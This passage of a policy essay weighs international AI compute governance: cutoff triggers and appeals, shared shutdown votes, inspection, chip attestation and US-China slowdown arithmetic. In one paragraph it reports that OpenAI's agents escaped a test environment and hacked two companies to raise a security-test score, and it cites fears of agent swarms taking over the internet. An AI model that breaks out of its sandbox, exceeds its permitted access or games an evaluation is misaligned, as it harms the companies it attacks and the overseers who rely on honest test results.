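- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
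- how easy it is to discover

By Anthropic's account, the technique that led to the June order would score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same things. A company judging its own model has an incentive to give it a low score, so foreign governments would want someone else to apply the scale.

Advance notice of a cutoff mainly lowers *L*, because a lab with 30 days' warning can copy its models and look for other chips. A right of appeal lowers *q*, because officials are less likely to issue a poorly justified order if an outsider will review it. But in an emergency, 30 days might be enough time to finish a dangerous training run. A compromise would let the government stop service at once but require an independent panel to approve the order within two weeks.

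The United Nations lets people on its sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State ask an independent ombudsperson to review their listing. If the ombudsperson recommends removing a name, it comes off after 60 days unless the whole sanctions committee agrees to keep it or a member takes the question to the Security Council. Foreign customers of cloud companies have no comparable review and can appeal only to the agency that issued the order affecting them and to the American courts.

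A treaty could also guarantee that members will keep their access unless they break its rules. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* compares this idea with the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. The agency's members must hold emergency reserves and act together when supplies fail. Members of an AI treaty might promise to pause some of their less urgent work and lend the chips to a member that had lost access. This lending would lower *L* even if the guarantee failed.

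No such agreement exists yet. The closest example in the essay is a 2025 framework between France and the United Arab Emirates, which covers a large data center in France for Emirati use and "virtual data embassies" to protect data held abroad. Reiners argues that the United States should guarantee Europe access to its AI, because Europeans who fear being cut off turn to other suppliers.

### Sharing the power to shut down

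Requiring several governments to agree before anyone cuts off a member would also lower *q*. Suppose each of three governments, deciding independently, would support an abusive shutdown with probability 0.2 and a justified one with probability 0.9.

| Rule | Chance of an abusive shutdown | Chance of acting in a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Two of the three must agree | 0.10 | 0.97 |
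| All three must agree | 0.01 | 0.73 |

The two-of-three rule halves the chance of abuse and makes a real emergency less likely to go unanswered, because one reluctant government cannot block a shutdown. Requiring all three governments to agree makes abuse very unlikely but would prevent a shutdown in about a quarter of emergencies. Close allies would not decide independently, though, so the chance of abuse would be higher than the table shows. Including China would make the votes more independent, but might lead to deadlock whenever a shutdown affected an ally of China or the United States.

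Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would need permission from several parties before they could run a very large training job. Some nuclear weapons have a similar lock, but nobody has built such a system for AI data centers. A partial version of shared approval exists for surveillance, where Europol checks American requests for European payment records.

Governments would also have to give up some of their ordinary legal powers. Even with an elaborate voting scheme, the US government could send Amazon an order under its export laws unless Congress limited those laws to fit the treaty.

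### Inspectors and proofs

Inspectors who answer to an international body are less likely to pass what they learn to one country's spies. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear sites on this principle, and a state may refuse particular inspectors. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes something similar for AI, with a UN process on verification and a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary.

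Some companies have accepted outside inspectors. Anthropic has begun giving evaluators, including the American nonprofit METR, lasting access similar to an employee's, as Amodei had promised. But these evaluators inspect the company with its permission, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept an American nonprofit as a neutral judge of whether the United States was complying with a treaty.

A more ambitious idea is to prove that a lab followed the rules without showing anyone its work. Inspectors would learn little worth stealing, which would reduce the spying part of *L*. Some chips already support a simple form of this, called *attestation*, by producing signed statements about their software. Proving that a whole data center stayed under a limit would also require a reliable record of each chip's work.

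*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one way for inspectors to check how a developer trained its models. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model in its memory, a short code that inspectors could match against the model but could not use to rebuild it. The developer would keep a record of its training that accounted for every fingerprint. Inspectors would pick chips at random and check their fingerprints against that record, using computers that both sides trusted.

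The sample can be small. Suppose a developer uses 2 percent of its chips for a secret run and the inspectors examine 200 chips. The chance that they miss every chip involved is:

0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

Inspectors would therefore catch the run about 98 percent of the time. Governments would also have to track chip sales, since inspectors cannot sample chips in a building they don't know about.

In a RAND study, Baker and colleagues (2025) describe several other ways to check, including separate devices that monitor the chips from outside and programs that protect whistleblowers. They note that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools. The tools would also have to resist tampering by a government that controls the building, and researchers with physical access defeated trusted processors in 2025.

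Each side would also have to trust the other's chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, which the company denied. Beijing would probably reject proofs that depended on an American company's secret keys, and Washington would probably reject proofs that depended on Huawei's. A monitoring device that engineers from both countries designed and took apart together might satisfy both governments.

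| Proposal | Effect on *q* | Effect on *L* | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published triggers | Lower | Little change | Compute thresholds; the jailbreak scale is a draft |
| Notice and appeal | Lower | Lower if there is time to move | UN reviews for one terrorism list, nothing for compute |
| Guaranteed access | Lower if members keep their word | Lower if members lend chips | Only a proposal |
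| Shared control of shutdowns | Lower | Little change | Joint checks on payment data, nothing for compute |
| Third-party inspection | Lower for spying | Little change | Evaluators inside some companies |
| Attestation | Little change | Lower for spying | Proofs about single machines, not whole data centers |

One reform may not be enough. If shared control lowered *q* from 0.2 to 0.12, the state in the example would still expect to lose 0.12 × 100 = 12 and would stay out. It would also stay out if guaranteed chips instead lowered *L* from 100 to 60, because the expected loss would be 0.2 × 60 = 12. With both reforms, the expected loss would fall to 0.12 × 60 = 7.2, and the state would join.

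### The calls to slow down

Interest in such agreements grew quickly in the summer of 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a security test. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterward that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare.

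A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The letter asked for the ability to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. In a statement included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the letter and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

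Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) went further in September and called for slower progress now. He wrote that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Democracies would then agree on limits and finally seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

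*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices on September 29. In November, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) a law with "speed limits" to stop AI from improving itself without human control. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wanted to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

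In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and that the industry should not regulate itself. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. A slowdown that the leading company designs and the leading country enforces would be easy to mistake for an effort to stay ahead.

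### Whether one country's providers could enforce a slowdown

The US government could enforce a slowdown on American labs if it had the legal authority and the will. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, so it could limit both labs by regulating a few cloud companies. Google and Meta own their chips, so enforcing a limit on them would require inspectors. A foreign government would still have to trust the US government's assurance that no American agency was running a secret project.

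American providers could slow Chinese labs much less. By the higher estimates, rented chips supply about a third of Chinese companies' compute. Suppose the United States paused its own labs and cut off all of those rentals. With the earlier assumption that effective compute grows twelvefold a year, the time a Chinese lab would need to make up the loss is:

ln 1.5 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.16 years, or about 2 months

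Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about 7 months, so if American labs paused, Chinese labs would catch up after roughly 9 months. That is less time than the year or two Amodei hopes a pause would gain. For this reason, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) concludes that a slowdown by one country alone does not work.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, think an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. That would lengthen the 9 months, but nobody knows by how much. The effect might matter most at first, while Chinese labs were still learning to do without American models to imitate.

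Other countries might accept a slowdown more readily than China would, because few of them have labs near the frontier and a slower race would give them time to adapt. They would still want assurance that Washington would not use the same controls in a trade dispute. Guaranteed access to cloud computing would matter more to them than inspection, since they would have few large training runs to inspect.

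Amodei says pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up the American lead, and Anthropic separately argues that democracies must keep their advantage in compute. China would therefore have to accept falling further behind as a stated aim of the plan, in addition to the risk of abuse. A Chinese official could reasonably refuse even if they agreed with Amodei about every danger.

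A slowdown would have a better chance if each government ordered its own providers to enforce the same limit and let the other verify compliance. Concentration would help both, because Beijing can command a few large companies as easily as Washington can. China might also ask for chips in return, and the United States could offer to sell them to data centers that accepted inspection. Amodei insists on keeping export controls, which would rule out that bargain.

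Neither government has proposed it publicly. Trump and Xi will probably meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to deal with tariffs.
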